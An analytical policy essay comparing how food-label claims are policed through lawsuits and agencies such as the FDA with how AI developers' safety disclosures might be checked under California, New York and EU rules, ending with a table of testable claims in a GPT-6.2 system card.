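In September 2007 Coca-Cola began promoting a Minute Maid drink with the words "Pomegranate Blueberry" on the front. The drink was 99.4 percent apple and grape juice, and a litre contained about 3 millilitres of pomegranate juice and 2 millilitres of blueberry. The label also carried a picture of the fruits and, in much smaller type, the words "Flavored Blend of 5 Juices".

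The small type mattered because of an FDA rule. If the name of a juice blend mentions only juices that aren't the main ones, the maker must either give their percentages or indicate that they are there as flavouring. Coca-Cola relied on the second option.

POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola in 2008 under the Lanham Act and California law. The trial court ruled for Coca-Cola on the name and label of its juice without holding a trial, reasoning that the FDA had already decided how companies should name juice blends and that Coca-Cola had followed the rules. POM appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost again. The judges thought that Congress had given the job of regulating juice labels to the FDA and that courts should defer to its expertise, but they didn't hold that following FDA rules always protects a company from a Lanham Act suit.

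In June 2014 the Supreme Court reversed this decision 8–0. *POM Won* (Tushnet, 2014), a law professor's summary, explains the reasoning. Neither statute barred suits like POM's, and the two had existed side by side since 1946. When Congress overrode some state labelling laws in 1990, it left other federal laws alone. The justices also thought competitors could contribute something the FDA couldn't, because their awareness of unfair practices "may be far more immediate and accurate" than regulators'. The FDA doesn't approve juice labels in advance or pursue every bad one, so without competitors' suits, food labels might be policed less than the labels of less regulated products.

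The federal government had proposed a compromise under which POM could challenge the label's layout but not the name, which FDA rules arguably authorised. The justices rejected it, partly because courts would struggle to separate what a rule authorises from what it merely tolerates. They also seem to have had some sympathy with POM's customers. At the hearing, Justice Anthony Kennedy told Coca-Cola's side, "Don't make me feel bad because I thought that this was pomegranate juice."

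### POM lost at trial

POM's Supreme Court win only allowed its case to be heard. On 21 March 2016, after a six-day trial, a Los Angeles jury sided with Coca-Cola, according to BeverageDaily's *POM fails to convince jury that Coca-Cola's labels misled shoppers* (2016). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) describes the verdict as unanimous, and Uffelman, Kilaru and Matheson (2016), in *Jury Finds Coca Cola's Pomegranate Beverage Did Not Mislead Consumers*, put POM's claim at $77 million. Shen and colleagues mistakenly write that POM "successfully sued" Coca-Cola.

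POM Wonderful and Coca-Cola agreed on what was in the bottle but disagreed about whether the label misled people, and the jury evidently didn't think it did. A laboratory test of the juice couldn't settle that dispute, because it depended on what shoppers took "Pomegranate Blueberry" to mean.

The case also took nearly eight years. Coca-Cola stopped selling the drink because of poor sales in May 2014, a month before the Supreme Court ruled. Frontier AI developers often replace a model within months, so a suit that took this long would end long after customers had stopped using the model.

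### When federal law blocks a state claim

Consumers suing under state law face an obstacle that didn't stop POM, called pre-emption. In 1990 Congress barred states from imposing any nutrition labelling requirement "not identical" to the federal ones, because it wanted labels to be uniform across the country. A shopper suing in California must therefore show that the label would also break the federal rules.

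Those rules call for testing a nutrition figure on a composite of 12 packages from one lot. Courts disagreed for years about whether a plaintiff had to run that test before suing. Sullivan (2015), a blog post by a lawyer, describes a suit that failed because the plaintiff had tested a single bottle. The judge reasoned that holding a company to a different test imposes a different requirement.

In February 2016 a federal judge in Texas dismissed 11 suits over Whole Foods' store-brand Greek yogurt for the same reason, as Morrison Foerster's *Court Dismisses Whole Foods Yogurt MDL* reports. The label listed 2 grams of sugar per serving, and the FDA would have allowed up to 2.4. *Consumer Reports* had measured an average of 11.4 grams in six samples, a gap much too large to blame on ordinary variation. The suits failed because of how the magazine had tested the yogurt, so the court never had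 to decide how much sugar it contained.

The rule has since become easier for plaintiffs, at least in the western states. Jacob Scheibe bought a workout powder called Hydro BCAA whose label listed zero carbohydrates and zero calories. He sent a 100-gram sample to an independent laboratory, which used FDA-approved methods and found 5.68 grams of carbohydrate and 51 calories per serving. The trial court dismissed his suit because he hadn't followed the 12-package process, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal (*Scheibe v. ProSupps USA, LLC*, S.D. Cal. 2023; 9th Cir. 2025).

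The appeals judges asked only whether Scheibe's result made it plausible that the full test would find a violation. The FDA lets a company print zero for up to 0.5 grams of carbohydrate or 5 calories. If Scheibe's sample were one of 12 and the other 11 contained no carbohydrate, the composite would average 5.68 ÷ 12, or 0.47 grams, and would just pass. If the other 11 averaged even 0.03 grams each, the composite would reach the limit. So the label could be lawful only if Scheibe's sample was an outlier and the others contained almost no carbohydrate.

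The judges also thought it might be impractical to make a customer test a random sample of a lot before discovery, since the maker controls the inventory. But they decided only that Scheibe's suit could continue, and ProSupps can still win if later tests show that the label complies.

A second kind of pre-emption can block suits that rest entirely on federal food law. In *Bubak v. Golo* (2025), a consumer sued under California's Unfair Competition Law over a supplement whose marketing allegedly implied that it could mitigate or prevent disease. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Supplement Marketing Claims as Impliedly Preempted* (2025), the court affirmed the dismissal because the whole claim depended on a breach of the federal act, which only the federal government may enforce. A year earlier, the same court had let a suit over baby food labels go ahead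 because the violation was plain and needed no judgment from the FDA.

A consumer's claim therefore has to match federal law closely without asking the court to decide something Congress left to the FDA. A suit over a clearly wrong calorie figure can meet both requirements, but suits over many vaguer kinds of deception can't.

### Eleven grams of protein

The front of a box of Kashi Go Cinnamon Crisp cereal advertised "11g Protein". Elena Nacarino and other shoppers sued Kashi, and another group sued Kellogg over similar claims. They argued that the figure was false because Kashi calculated it from the nitrogen content, and that it was misleading because the body can't use all of the protein in such cereals.

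The plaintiffs lost in *Nacarino v. Kashi Co.* (9th Cir. 2023) because FDA rules let companies estimate protein from nitrogen. A number produced that way isn't false under federal law, and state law can't require a better method, even if measuring the amino acids directly would be more accurate.

The judges were more sympathetic on protein quality. A company that advertises protein on the front of a package must also list a percentage of the daily value in the Nutrition Facts panel, adjusted for how well the body can use the protein. The daily value is 50 grams, so if 20 grams of protein is listed as 30 percent instead of 40, its quality score is 0.75. A front-label claim could be misleading if the panel omitted the percentage, but the shoppers hadn't alleged that it did. Perkins Coie's *Food & Consumer Packaged Goods Litigation*, a 2025 review by a law firm that defends food companies, describes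 several newer suits that allege this omission.

The decision relied on an earlier protein-spiking case, *Durnford v. MusclePharm* (2018), in which a customer alleged that a supplement maker had inflated its protein figure by adding other nitrogen compounds. The court held that federal law blocked his claim about the figure in the nutrition panel because the FDA allows manufacturers to calculate protein from nitrogen content. It let him pursue a separate claim that the label misdescribed what the protein was made of. A customer who bought the glycine-spiked whey powder described earlier might also be unable to sue over the protein figure.

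So a method that regulators have approved can protect a figure that everyone involved knows to be poor. An AI plaintiff would avoid this obstacle because the state AI acts have no official test method, but would have to persuade a judge from scratch that the developer's method gave a false answer.

### What the suits are about

By Perkins Coie's count, annual food and drink class action filings rose from 45 in 2010 to 331 in 2021. They fell to 187 in 2023, rose to 296 in 2024, and fell to 221 in 2025. California and New York accounted for 199 of the 221. *Food, beverage sector face record number of class action lawsuits* (Long, 2022) gives an earlier version of the firm's figures, with 19 cases in 2008 and 325 in 2021.

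These totals are weak evidence of how many labels are false. Most of the disputes in the 2025 review concern wording, such as "all natural" on a drink that contains citric acid or "made with simple ingredients" on ice pops that are mostly sugar and water. A lawyer can find these by reading packets in a supermarket, but finding a false vitamin A figure takes a laboratory test.

Very few suits reach a jury, and most end in a settlement or a judge's ruling. Lawyers who spoke to BeverageDaily after the POM trial could name only one other recent verdict in such a case. Judges' rulings in 2025 were mixed. A New York judge let shoppers proceed with a suit against Pepperidge Farm over "No Artificial Flavors or Preservatives", while an Illinois judge dismissed a similar suit over a bagel dip because the plaintiff offered no facts showing that its citric acid was artificial. An Illinois court also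 dismissed a suit alleging microplastics in Fiji bottled water because the plaintiffs had cited tests of other brands.

In November 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, broke up a class action claiming that Folgers coffee cans overstated how many cups they would make. The judges found that many buyers had not read the statement, did not care about it, or read it differently, so a court would have to consider each buyer's claim individually. The same objection would be a problem for a class action by chatbot subscribers, because few of them have ever opened a system card.

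### Did suits make labels more accurate?

Critics of the suits see them as a business run by lawyers. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2022) reported that suits over food and drink labels made up about 60 percent of New York's consumer class actions. Perkins Coie describes the same law firms filing near-identical complaints against one brand after another. In May 2026 a California court dismissed a suit over Carnation Breakfast Essentials, a Nestlé drink labelled "10g protein". The plaintiff didn't dispute the 10 grams but complained that the front of the package showed the drink's 11 grams of sugar less prominently (Foley & Lardner's *Sweet Victory in Nutritional Drink Labeling Suit* (2026)). If most suits resemble that one, they do little to make labels more accurate.

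In defence of private suits, Negowetti (2014) argues in *Food Labeling Litigation* that the FDA lacks the resources and legal authority to keep labels truthful, and that the suits expose these gaps. Consumer groups that supported POM at the Supreme Court argued that FDA regulation and private suits can easily coexist (Public Citizen, *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola*).

I think both sides are partly right, since a weak regulator leaves room for lawyers to sue, and the lawyers pick the cases that pay. But the evidence that labels became more accurate is weak. Basso (2015), writing for a consumer website about class actions, reports that Pepsi and Campbell Soup dropped "natural" claims because of lawsuits. Dropping a vague word may stop some shoppers from being misled, but it doesn't correct any number on the nutrition panel. Hooker, Simons and Parasidis (2018) identified 22 class actions over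 "natural" labels and concluded that regulators should set clear limits on the word. Those limits would probably settle more than further lawsuits would.

A better test would measure the same kind of product before and after a wave of suits. European officials did something similar for horse meat when they repeated their DNA tests a year later. Nobody seems to have done this for label lawsuits.

### Sesame in the bread

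A company that fears its label may be wrong can also change the product to match the label. In 2021 Congress made sesame the ninth major allergen, and from January 2023 companies had to declare it on packaged food. Bakeries often make seeded and plain buns on the same equipment. To sell the plain ones without declaring sesame, a bakery had to keep stray seeds out of them. That took a lot of cleaning and still left some risk of a recall or a lawsuit.

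Several large bakers and restaurant chains found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any and list it as an ingredient. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies lost foods they had been eating safely. The FDA said that it didn't support the practice but that it was legal. But in 2024 the agency warned Bimbo Bakeries, one of the country's largest bread makers, for listing sesame in products that didn't contain it.

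AI developers have similar options. A developer worried about being sued over its claim that a model can't give useful help with hacking could test the model more thoroughly. It could also replace the claim with one that is nearly impossible to falsify, such as "the model may provide some assistance with cyber tasks", and use it in every system card. Readers would then have no false statement to complain about, but the sentence wouldn't help them tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

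### Who could sue an AI developer

None of the three state AI acts lets the public sue over a false safety disclosure, so a private plaintiff would have to use an older law:

| Plaintiff | Likely law | Injury | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | State consumer protection law | Money spent on a service the customer would not have bought, or would have bought for less | The statement was false, and the customer relied on it |
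| Injured user, or the user's family | Negligence and product liability | Death, illness or financial loss | Chat logs, the developer's internal warnings, and proof that the model contributed to the harm |
| Rival developer | Lanham Act | Lost sales or reputation | Tests of the same model version, and signs that buyers were misled |
| Shareholder | Federal securities law | A fall in the share price once the truth came out | A false statement that mattered to investors and, in many cases, proof of intent |

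California's SB 53 itself gives a private claim only to employees. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that staff who manage the gravest risks can seek a court order and legal fees if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Once an employee alleges retaliation, the company has to justify its actions. Such a suit concerns how the company treated the employee, but it could reveal the test results that worried the employee.

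Kumayama and colleagues add that California's False Advertising Law may apply to the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes developers publish. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break another statute, though it is unclear whether a court would accept a breach of SB 53 as the basis for a private claim. A customer who won could get restitution or a court order, but not civil penalties. Someone who pays $20 a month could get at most $240 in restitution for a year.

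A hospital or a bank would make a stronger plaintiff than an individual subscriber because its purchasing staff may have read the system card before signing and kept emails that prove it. A large customer could also write the developer's claims into the contract, and then wouldn't need a consumer law to sue.

Pre-emption is a smaller problem here than in food, because no federal statute prescribes what a system card must contain. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws and didn't pass it. A later federal disclosure law could still copy the food rule, and customers would then have to show that a system card broke federal standards to sue under state law.

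People harmed by a chatbot can sue without a disclosure law. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, mainly for product liability and negligence. In a case like theirs, a false disclosure would be evidence. If a company had published a reassuring test result while its own staff were reporting the opposite, a jury would probably consider that relevant.

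Discovery could therefore let plaintiffs check some published claims against the company's files, but mainly the claims connected with the injury. A suit over a suicide would uncover records about how the model handled distressed users and probably little about biological weapons. A plaintiff injured because of a false claim about catastrophic risk, the kind of claim the state acts cover, would be suing after the catastrophe had happened.

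Rival AI developers have the skills and computing power to check each other's claims. They run the same public tests, and any of them can buy access to a released model. The Supreme Court's argument in POM Wonderful about competitors' expertise applies even better to them than to juice companies, which knew little about juice that a laboratory didn't.

Rivals would still have trouble winning. A rival would first have to persuade a court that a system card is advertising and not just a technical document. According to the Congressional Research Service, an unsupported claim doesn't automatically violate the Lanham Act, so the rival would also need to prove the claim false or misleading. If a developer runs a weak test and writes that it "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, that statement may be literally true, and the rival would then need evidence that it misled customers.

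Lost sales would be even harder to prove. Companies choose a model for its coding scores and price, so an inflated coding score could take business from a rival, but a false claim that a model falls short of a bioweapons threshold would rarely decide a sale. Rivals also have reason not to sue each other, since a developer that sues over another's system card invites scrutiny of its own. Shen and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's claims about preventing disease while POM was suing Coca-Cola.

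Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which will open it to a kind of shareholder suit that Google and Meta already face. Before a public sale, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue if the statement contained a false claim that mattered to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A system card isn't normally part of the registration statement, so this rule would cover its claims only if the company repeated them there.

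For other public statements, shareholders mostly rely on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and must set out specific facts pointing to this before discovery. A shareholder suing over a safety test would therefore probably need a whistleblower, a leak or an official investigation first, while a customer suing over a calorie figure can start with one laboratory result.

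Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). CFO Dive (2026) reports that the largest group of these cases concerned AI development, followed by data centers and hardware.

The sums could be much larger than the penalties in the state acts. If investors bought 100 million shares while a false statement stood, and the price fell by $5 when the truth came out, they would have lost $500 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. That difference might lead a company's lawyers to check a system card more carefully than the Attorney General's office could.

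But a shareholder has no case unless the price falls. If a developer understates its model's hacking ability, the truth could frighten investors when it comes out, or it could persuade them that the company's product is more valuable, in which case the price would rise and shareholders would have no case.

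## What regulators could afford to check: the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the new AI offices

Lawsuits mostly reach the false claims that cost somebody money. For the rest, the public depends on agencies, which can check only what their staff, budgets and legal powers allow. GAO's 2008 audit of the FDA is still the best public account of those limits for food labels. At the time, about ten people at FDA headquarters worked on food labelling, and the agency oversaw more than 65,000 domestic food companies. In 2026, California's governor proposed ten posts to carry out SB 53, which covers perhaps a dozen AI developers.

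### Ten people and 65,000 companies

The number of domestic food firms grew by more than a quarter between 2001 and 2007, while the number the FDA inspected, including inspections that states made under contract, fell from 14,721 to 14,566. Inspectors therefore reached 22 percent of firms in 2007, down from 29 percent in 2001. At the 2007 rate, each firm would be inspected about once every four and a half years. The FDA inspected 211 foreign food firms in 2001 and fewer than 100 in 2007, although tens of thousands were shipping food to the United States.

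These visits were mainly for safety, so officials usually looked at a company's labels when they were already there to check its hygiene.

The FDA's labelling specialists worked in a headquarters office that also handled nutrition and dietary supplements. The office had 65 full-time staff in 2007, its fewest in nine years. Food labelling accounted for 10.5 of them and $1.3 million. These figures understate the FDA's total effort on labelling because they leave out investigators' time, which the FDA did not record by subject. But the agency's food inspection and enforcement staff had also shrunk, from 2,217 in 2003 to 1,806 in 2007, and its food budget had only kept up with inflation.

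The shortage affected more of the agency's records than the missing 2007 test results. Nobody had analysed the laboratory results for trends in the previous ten years. An official told GAO that the agency had always wanted software for this but lacked the staff to develop it. Consumers sent in about 2,600 labelling complaints from 2001 to 2007, but staff logged them so inconsistently that managers couldn't easily see the outcome of each. A complaint that involved no injury could wait until the company's next scheduled inspection, which might be several years away.

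A regulator that can test only a few hundred products a year needs to use each result to decide where to look next, but the FDA was discarding most of that information.

### From warning letter to injunction

GAO's figures show how rarely the FDA used the strongest of its tools against bad labels:

| Response | What it does | Use for labelling violations |
|---|---|---|
| Untitled letter | Asks a company to correct a minor violation | No central record until 2008 |
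| Regulatory meeting | Brings the company in to discuss a violation | No central record |
| Warning letter | Tells the company, publicly, that enforcement may follow | 463 in six years |
| Seizure | A court takes the goods off the market | 21 in ten years |
| Injunction | A court orders the company to stop | 2 in ten years |

That comes to about 77 warning letters and two seizures a year, and one injunction every five years. In a typical year, about one domestic food firm in 850 received a warning letter about its labels, and this overstates the rate because some letters went to foreign firms.

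The low numbers could mean that the letters work. The FDA publishes them where retailers and competitors can read them, and a company that fixes its label gives the agency no reason to go to court. The low numbers could also mean that companies had little to fear from ignoring a letter. The FDA couldn't tell which, because it didn't track whether companies had corrected their violations.

The case of Natural Ovens, a bakery, suggests that a company could ignore the FDA for years. FDA staff inspected the bakery in September 2001 and twice in 2002, and the agency sent a warning letter in April 2003. The injunction came in February 2006, after what the FDA described in its documents as 20 years of noncompliance. Warning letters had also become slower. By 2008 the FDA aimed to send one within about four months of finding a violation, compared with 30 working days a few years earlier.

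Recalls removed far more mislabeled food from shops than the courts did. Labeling was at least part of the reason for 409 of the 1,295 food recalls between 2003 and 2007. In almost 57 percent of those, the FDA rated the danger as high, for example because the label left out an allergen. Putting undeclared allergens ahead of understated calorie counts is sensible, since an undeclared nut can kill someone, but it gives wrong numbers a low priority.

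At the border, officials check packages without access to the recipe or the factory. When refusing imports from 2002 to 2007, they cited 27,339 labelling violations, of which a quarter were for missing nutrition information, 12 percent for missing English and only 2 percent for false or misleading information. They examined more than twice as many product lines for labelling in 2007 as in 2002 (34,215, up from 16,275), but refused slightly fewer.

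Misleading labels were even harder to police. FDA officials told GAO that they generally did not act against them because they believed the courts would require research on how consumers understood the label, which the agency couldn't afford. An attorney general who wants to show that a system card is misleading, even though every sentence in it is literally true, may have to pay for similar research.

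A later GAO audit looked at claims about what a food does for the body, such as helping the immune system, and recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to see companies' evidence. The FDA declined in 2013, citing competing priorities and reduced resources. It also declined to tell inspectors how to spot doubtful claims, saying nobody could teach them enough to judge whether a claim was false. GAO replied that it only wanted inspectors to notice suspicious claims and pass them to someone who could judge them.

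### The FDA since the audit

In 2011 Congress set inspection targets for the first time. The FDA must ensure that high-risk domestic food facilities are inspected at least every three years and the others at least every five. In January 2025 GAO reported that the agency had missed its targets every year since fiscal 2018, partly because of the pandemic and partly because it was short of investigators. The FDA averaged about 900 foreign inspections a year, against a target of 19,200. A few months later the Department of Health and Human Services cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts spared inspectors, though inspectors also depend on laboratory and office staff.

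Even a fully met target wouldn't show whether labels had become more accurate, because it counts visits.

### What the Department of Agriculture does differently

The Department of Agriculture regulates meat, poultry and some egg products, which leaves the FDA with about 80 percent of the food supply. The department's inspectors must be present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, and they visit plants that process meat at least once per shift. The department also doesn't have to go to court before detaining meat it believes is mislabeled. Over three months in 2006, its import investigators detained 15 shipments. Congress gave the FDA a narrower detention power in 2002, but the agency had not used it by 2008.

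Unlike the FDA, the department also approves labels before sale. A company that wants to print "raised without antibiotics" must send in the label and documents supporting the claim. Plainer labels that follow the rules count as approved without review.

There is little evidence that any of this makes labels more accurate. The Department of Agriculture's 300-product test in 1996 could be compared with the FDA's test that year, which used the same method, but GAO's record of the department's test ends before the contractor had reported. Any difference would also be hard to interpret, because calculating the nutrition panel for sausages poses different problems than calculating it for breakfast cereal.

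The best evidence suggests that prior approval doesn't ensure accurate labels. In 2024 the Department of Agriculture tested cattle headed for the "raised without antibiotics" market and found antibiotic residues in about 20 percent of the samples, even though its staff had approved that claim based on documents. Approval on paper didn't ensure that melatonin pills matched their labels in Canada either.

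An inspector's presence also guarantees little beyond what the inspector is there to check. The California meat company whose workers used forklifts to push sick cows to slaughter had Department of Agriculture inspectors on site.

All this costs far more than the FDA's approach. The department's inspection service spends more than $1 billion a year on roughly 6,500 plants, or over $150,000 each. Most of that pays for checking carcasses and hygiene, so it would be unfair to judge the spending by the accuracy of labels, but the figure is a useful guide to the price of keeping an official on site. At the same rate, covering twelve AI developers would cost under $2 million a year, though an inspector able to follow a model evaluation would cost much more than a poultry inspector.

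### California's ten posts

Under the governor's proposal for the budget year that began in July 2026, the Attorney General's department would get eight posts and $2.2 million for SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services would get two posts and $618,000, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both items open, so the final amounts may differ.

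Emergency Services has 1,914 posts in all and handles wildfires, disaster grants and the state's 911 system. The budget that proposed the two AI posts also proposed three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan the rescue of pets in evacuations. The AI staff would set up one channel for incident reports and another for developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Both kinds of document now go through a portal linked from the page of the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This work does not include checking whether the summaries are true.

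Legislative analysts had expected the office to need more. According to the California Legislature (2025), receiving the summaries, reviewing incidents and writing annual reports might cost in the low millions of dollars a year. According to another California Legislature analysis, the office estimated that a different AI bill would cost it $4.6 million in the first year for six posts, including software and training to keep staff up to date with AI. That is about $770,000 a post, compared with $309,000 under SB 53.

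The Attorney General's department did better. When the bill still required it to review incident reports and read auditors' summaries, it asked for eight staff and said it couldn't absorb the cost without new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). The request was for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with some money for outside consultants. Late amendments removed the audits and moved the incident reports to Emergency Services, but the governor still proposed eight posts, which should leave more time for investigations.

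The department's plans for cases against illegal online gambling offer a rough guide to how many cases such a team could bring. It asked for two attorneys, a legal secretary and money for consultants, at $1.1 million a year, and expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. Each case would therefore cost between $1.65 million and $3.3 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a suit over a single false statement would probably cost the state more than it could win. An attorney general might still sue to set a precedent, but is unlikely to do so over a borderline claim.

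The department may also have to defend the law. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California's and New York's could be "prime targets". The governor's budget proposed an additional $10 million a year for the department's legal fights with the federal government, more than four times the amount proposed for enforcing SB 53.

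The FDA can write to a company several times before going to court. Under SB 53, the Attorney General's only formal enforcement tool is a civil suit, although the office can send a letter first. Industry groups asked for 60 days to correct any violation before the state could sue, but the legislature didn't agree. A formal warning step might have helped both sides, since a small team could send many more letters than it could file suits.

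### New York charges the developers

New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years, and pay a pro rata share of the office's operating costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the office spent $5 million a year and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

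In 2008 the FDA could charge medical device makers for reviewing their applications, but it had no such power over food companies, and it asked Congress for a fee on those that failed an inspection and needed another. Congress granted the fee in 2011, but the FDA then delayed billing companies.

GAO generally advises that users pay for a service that mainly benefits them and that taxpayers pay for one that benefits everybody. Checking safety disclosures seems to be the second kind. The argument for charging developers anyway is that they create the need for checking, and that a fee protects the office when the state cuts its budget. The companies would then be paying their own checker, as PCA did. But a developer couldn't take its money to a more lenient office, so the fee would be closer to the central pool that improved the audits in Gujarat.

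The office also has broad authority to write rules and may add reporting or publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's agencies lack this power. The New York office might use it to ask for the test logs behind a claim or to standardise how developers report a score, though it is not yet clear how far it will go. Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

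The office itself can fine a developer only over its statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine is $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The state's Attorney General handles false claims about catastrophic risk.

Both bodies are very new. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by November it had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and had opened registration for developers. Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI unit on 17 November. The unit will have much other work, since Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes its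 job as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy from AI harms in general.

Three states will soon collect confidential summaries, and comparing them would take little work. If a developer described the same internal model differently to New York and California, regulators could ask it to explain the difference, though this check would mostly catch careless developers. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange these reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

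### Brussels has the powers and Washington has the testers

Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had stronger legal powers over general-purpose models than any of the American bodies. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose the fines mentioned earlier. A state investigator would need roughly these powers to check a capability claim without going to court first.

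In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 people in the AI Office. Many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, so far fewer could run a model evaluation. The office also has more to check than American state regulators do. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's rules cover a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation, than any American state law.

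The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government but has no enforcement powers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement standards and doesn't regulate. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, the White House considered making some form of government review mandatory, but its June order kept participation voluntary.

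CAISI's job is to assess what models can do and what that means for national security. It could easily discover that a system card was wrong, but it has no duty to say so publicly and cannot impose penalties.

| Body | Staff and money | What it can do about a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | 8 posts and $2.2 million proposed | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 posts and $618,000 proposed | Receive reports and summaries |
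| New York's AI office | First full-time hire in September 2026; developers pay its costs | Write rules; fine developers that don't register |
| New York Attorney General | New unit announced in November 2026 | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 people in 2025, across all its work | Demand evidence, test models, order withdrawal, seek fines |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Test models, if the developer agrees |

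### Few developers, fewer experts

The optimistic argument is that each AI official would have far fewer companies to check. The FDA had one labelling specialist for every 6,200 domestic food companies, while California would have nearly one post for every developer. An official could read each system card in full, keep a file on each company, and notice when a developer quietly changes a threshold between versions of its safety framework, which is closer monitoring than any food regulator outside the meat plants has ever been able to do.

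The pessimistic argument is that a state can hardly hire the people it needs to check a single claim. To check a claim about biological weapons, it would need biologists and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model, and developers pay the second group very well. The proposal for California's Attorney General works out to about $275,000 a post, which has to cover overheads and consultants as well as salaries.

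Suppose that independently checking one dangerous-capability claim takes four specialists two weeks, or eight person-weeks. If 12 developers each release five models a year and every system card makes four such claims, checking all 240 would take 1,920 person-weeks. That is 40 specialists working full time, more than any of the state offices could employ. Checking one claim per developer per year, chosen by the regulator and announced only after release, would take 96 person-weeks, or two specialists. These inputs are guesses, but the smaller programme would remain affordable unless the estimated workload were several times too low.

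The optimists are right about the cost of a modest programme, but only if its specialists can get access to the model. Two skilled evaluators with ordinary customer access couldn't check a claim about a version without safeguards. To get them further access, California would need a lawyer and a court order, which would take time.

Staff also need to know what to look for, even when they are only checking whether something was published. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since 2023. A state audit in December 2025 found 17 violations where the city had found one, according to GLACIS (2026), which sells AI compliance services and so has an interest in the subject.

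GAO's advice to the FDA suggests a cheaper way to organise the work. State lawyers and analysts could read every disclosure and pass any that look inconsistent or oddly worded to people able to test the model. In the United States, CAISI's staff are the obvious choice. But none of the state acts entitles a state to CAISI's help, and the federal government, which runs CAISI, has been trying to overturn those acts. CAISI also works with the developers' consent, much as Hatfield depended on PCA for access. A developer that expected its test results to reach a state attorney general might not renew its agreement.

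## The GPT-6.2 Astra system card: which claims an outsider can test

A state lawyer reading a system card would want to know which of its claims an outsider could test, and claims within a single card vary a great deal in this respect. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Sixteen pages cover biological risks, and others cover hacking, AI that speeds up AI research, safeguards, and OpenAI's own use of the models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) comments on the card's main claims, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes much of the biology.

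### Six kinds of claim

The table gives one claim of each kind. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the benchmark score from OpenAI's launch announcement. The other claims come from the system card.

| Kind of claim | What OpenAI claims | Who could check it, and with what access | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost | Anyone with the tasks, a customer account and some money | A careful rerun with the same settings finds no gain |
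| Result of a private or hazardous test | Two pandemic scientists found the model weak at thinking up new biological threats | The two scientists, or specialists whom OpenAI lets use a version without safeguards | The scientists' internal report reached a different verdict |
| Safeguards | OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet | Customers can test the public product; testing one layer of protection takes a version with the other layers off | An earlier model had a protection that this one lacks |
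| Process | Nobody steered the model during runs of a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research | Sequitur's staff, or anyone with the logs | Someone stepped in halfway and OpenAI still counted the run |
| Internal use | OpenAI uses the models itself, under controls similar to those for customers | Employees, or an outsider with employee-like access | A team ran the model with the controls off |
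| Acceptable risk | GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI can still release it | Nobody can test the judgement, but experts can test the facts behind it | OpenAI's own experts had concluded the opposite |

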